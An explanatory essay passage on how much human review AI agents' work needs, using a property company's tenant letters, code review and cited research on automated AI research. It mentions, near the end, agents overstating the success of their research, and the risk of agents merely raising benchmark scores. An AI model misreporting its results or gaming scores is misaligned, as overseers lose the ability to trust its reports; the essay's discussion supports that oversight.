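Sometimes a reviewer adds nothing. Suppose two managers each approve 80 percent of the agent's letters at random. They will agree on 68 percent of the letters by chance, because both approve 64 percent and both reject 4 percent. Agreement of around 70 percent would then mean almost nothing, although it could mean a lot if each manager approved only half the letters. Before relying on one manager, the property company should give both the same 50 letters and compare their agreement with what chance would produce.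 If it is no higher, whether a letter is approved depends on which manager reviews it.

A program that follows one reasonable convention throughout is easier to maintain than one that mixes five, even if experts disagree about which is best. A single person could provide this consistency by choosing the convention, and she doesn't have to approve every change if software can check that the agent follows it.

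### Setting standards and reading samples

A person can write the standard, inspect a sample of the work, and revise the standard if the sample is poor. Suppose a property company's agent writes 400 letters a month to tenants in arrears, and 40 are poor. A manager who read them all at five minutes each would spend about 33 hours a month, and if she caught 60 percent of the poor letters, 16 would still go out.

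If she reads a random 40 instead, she needs little more than three hours, but the sample contains only about four poor letters and she catches two or three. Nearly 38 poor letters still go out, so sampling is much worse for this month's tenants than full review. The sample is useful because it can show her how to improve the agent. If she notices that the poor letters all mention court in the first paragraph, she can change the agent's instructions. If this lowers the share of poor letters from 10 percent to 3 percent, only 12 go out the following month, fewer than under full review.

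This works only if the faults have a common cause. If each letter is poor for a different reason, changing one instruction won't fix them. A sample of 40 is also too small to show gradual improvement. If four letters in the sample are poor, the true share of poor letters could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 24 percent.

Sampling suits letters better than code, because one bad letter does not make the next one worse. OpenAI's team noticed that coding agents imitate what they find in a program. An agent may therefore copy a poor design many times before a reviewer finds it in a sample. A software team should read the first example of any new design in full, then sample the changes that follow it. The team should also read every change to parts where a mistake is hard to undo, such as the structure of a database.

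### When a standard becomes testable enough

Where a good measure exists, people may add little even to difficult work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that make models less prone to ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, and used public benchmarks to measure success. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the results. The improvements also carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the agents had not worked on, which makes it less likely that the agents had only found ways to raise scores on the original benchmarks.

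Owen and Bye (2026), however, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of research without such a measure. Agents had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen, and their best efforts achieved 15 percent of its gains. Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", so an employer shouldn't rely on the agent's own report to judge whether the research succeeded.

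The property company could let an automatic judge replace the manager's reading of ordinary arrears letters under four conditions. The judge should agree with the managers about as often as they agree with each other, and clearly more often than chance. It should reject most of the fluent but bad letters that managers plant to test it. Whoever adjusts the agent should not see the letters used to test the judge, or the agent's instructions may end up fitting those letters. Finally, the company should wait long enough to see whether high-scoring letters lead to fewer complaints and more repayment plans.

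The manager may also be able to stop reading the letters before anyone has a good automatic judge. Epoch handed over part of its chart-making because the model had become good enough at it, even though no one had invented a test of good charts. The manager's grades on a large random sample of letters could justify the same step. The manager would then check a small sample each month in case a new model writes differently.

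Letters to bereaved tenants will probably never meet these conditions. If the company writes ten a year, it has too few to test an automatic judge or to learn much from a sample. The manager can read all ten in less than an hour.
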